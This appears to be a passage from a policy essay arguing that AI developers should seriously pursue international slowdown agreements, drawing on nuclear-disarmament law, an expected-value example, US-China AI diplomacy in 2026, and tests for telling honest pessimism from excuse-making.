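The International Court of Justice interpreted this duty in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges were deeply divided about whether using such weapons could ever be lawful, but they agreed unanimously that states must pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The court explained that states must not only negotiate but also achieve a precise result by doing so. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the United States has argued that Article VI requires the attempt but not the result.

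Earlier rulings describe good faith in negotiations. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the same court held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not when one side insists on its own position without considering any change to it. The tribunal that settled a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux in 1957 gave examples of bad faith, including breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, ignoring agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

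None of these tests depends on whether the talks are likely to succeed. Judges can apply them to a negotiation that is making no progress by looking at how each side behaves. An outsider could judge a developer in much the same way, although no developer has signed anything like Article VI. A company that publishes terms and then rejects every amendment would fail the tests, and so would one that takes eight months to answer a rival's letter.

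The nuclear precedent is also a warning, because the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes all still have nuclear weapons. When the Marshall Islands sued over the failure to negotiate, the court dismissed its cases against Britain, India and Pakistan in 2016 without deciding whether they had broken any duty. The duty had no timetable, and states could usually avoid a court ruling on it. A developer that wants others to take its efforts seriously should therefore commit to dates and let an outsider report whether it met them.

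### What a small chance is worth

Suppose a serious proposal would create a 2 percent chance of an agreement, and the agreement would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 15 percent to 10. On average, the proposal would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, it would save an average of 1,000 lives. If drafting, research and lobbying cost $50 million, that would be $50,000 per life saved, while American regulators have commonly accepted costs of more than $10 million to prevent one death.

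The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Average effect on the risk | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal creates the whole 2 percent chance | Falls by 0.1 points | $50,000 |
| There was already a 1.9 percent chance without it | Falls by 0.005 points | $1 million |
| The proposal also has a 10 percent chance of backfiring and adding 1 point of risk | No change | No lives saved |

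The second row is probably more realistic for a company that joins an existing campaign, and the proposal is still well worth making. The third row is more worrying because a clumsy offer might convince a rival that it is about to lose and should speed up, and even a modest chance of this cancels the benefit. That is a reason to word the offer carefully and sound out the other side first.

The example also leaves out the harm the agreement could do if it succeeded. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The agreement itself would save 50,000 lives on average, which is 5 percent of a million. If the slowdown delayed cures that would have saved more people than that, it would do more harm than good. For a catastrophe that killed 100 million, the threshold would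 be 5 million. This objection applies however likely the agreement is. A 2 percent chance of agreement can justify a proposal that takes little effort, but only if the agreement is worth having, and otherwise even a 90 percent chance would not justify it.

None of this would justify a developer in stopping alone, which costs far more than a proposal.

### Judgments of feasibility that did not last

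People have often misjudged which agreements were attainable. In November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. Many critics thought he had chosen terms that Moscow would never accept, and Soviet negotiators walked out two years later. But in December 1987, the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles of that kind. Optimists have also been wrong. The signatories of the 1963 test ban treaty declared that they sought an end to all nuclear tests, but the comprehensive treaty opened for signature in 1996 has still not come into force.

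AI offers a much quicker example. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable," but eight months later he wrote that companies must slow down. In January he had argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. He had also argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop without a means of enforcing the deal.

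The reversal is less complete than these two statements suggest. The January essay allowed for "a slight moderation," in which democracies would deny China chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully, under a common legal framework for their own companies. His September plan kept that idea, but he now hoped to gain an extra year or two, which would be more than a slight moderation.

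Amodei changed his mind because of the speed of self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. These made a slowdown more desirable but did not remove the obstacles he had listed in January. It seems that he looked harder for a way to get a slowdown when he came to want it more. Altman and Hassabis responded with endorsements within hours. The endorsements required little of them, and the January judgment could still prove right. But Amodei could not have learned how his rivals would respond until he asked them.

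### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

President Trump is the most obvious obstacle to agreement, though he has been less consistent than his harshest remarks suggest. On September 13 he said "whoever wins AI, wins," but accepted that there could be guardrails, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026). The next day he called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on November 19 he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

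Between those refusals, his administration opened talks. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions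 that use AI.

These measures give the two governments a place to discuss a limit on how fast anyone develops AI, though they don't impose one. A common vocabulary for tests would make such a limit easier to write.

China's position is harder to read than its angry response to Amodei suggests. The foreign ministry called for "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)), but its spokesman did not directly address the proposal to slow down (Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*). The state-run Global Times objected to the order of events, in which the United States would first choke off China's progress to widen the gap and then offer conditional talks. But China's minister of state security wanted a system for managing AI security risks set up faster, according to Business Standard. In Shenzhen,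 Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

These statements may be diplomatic courtesy. Goldstein thinks China is interested in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage. But the plan China rejected keeps the chip controls in place, so the rejection is weak evidence of how China would respond to a plan that relaxed them. The United States instead tightened the controls on November 16, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips.

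A binding limit on both countries therefore looks unlikely within a year, but nothing in the record shows it is impossible. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An American developer could ask the White House to raise one narrow issue there, such as whether China would match a waiting period and what proof each side would want.

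### Pausing before or after an agreement

The AI Futures Project wants a pause to come before negotiations, the reverse of the usual order. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, the United States should resume development only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. It should then proceed as slowly as it can without losing to China, while working to slow China down by other means.

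His main reason is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what other countries do. The other two would still apply if China joined a pause and inspectors confirmed it, so an agreement with Beijing would not necessarily persuade him. Yet at Davos in January he had preferred a world in which everyone paused, and he should say whether he still does.

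Amodei's first reason is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against Lifland's proposal, which ends the pause if China refuses to negotiate. A two-month pause would use up less than half of a lead that Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months, and Chinese laboratories would meanwhile lose some of the help they get from new American models.

Amodei's plan also has a timing problem, because the extra year or two he wants for alignment work is longer than the lead he describes. Either chip controls must hold China back for that long, or China must agree to slow down too. If the controls fail, he needs an agreement with China almost as much as Lifland does.

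A company can ask for a national pause even though it cannot order one. Someone who thinks Lifland asks for too much could still support a short pause with a fixed end, announced with an invitation to talks.

### Signs that "unattainable" is an excuse

An honest pessimist and a company looking for an excuse may make the same forecast. Their conduct should differ in several ways.

- **The company has never asked.** It predicts that a rival or a government will refuse, but cannot point to an offer that it made. Hassabis thinks a pause would need the whole world, so Google should be able to describe what it has done to bring others closer to one.
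- **Its forecast never changes.** A company that thought agreement hopeless before the dialogue with China began, and thinks it exactly as hopeless now, may not be looking at the evidence. Asking for a number makes this easier to spot.
- **It changes its objection when someone answers it.** It calls a limit infeasible until someone suggests how to enforce it, and then calls the same limit undesirable.
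- **It helps to maintain the obstacle.** It complains that nobody can verify restraint while refusing access to inspectors, or blames politicians for blocking a law after its leaders paid for their campaigns.
- **It dismisses long odds only when restraint is at stake.** Frontier developers spend heavily on research that will probably fail, because a success would be worth so much. A company that accepts a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough cannot wave away a 2 percent chance of an agreement without explaining the difference.
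- **It uses China to avoid limits that do not need China.** Chinese competition is a reason to worry about a long American halt. It is a poor reason to refuse embedded evaluators or the reporting of incidents.
- **It has no plan to ask again.** A company that believes the time is wrong should be able to say what would make it right, and who on its staff is watching for that.
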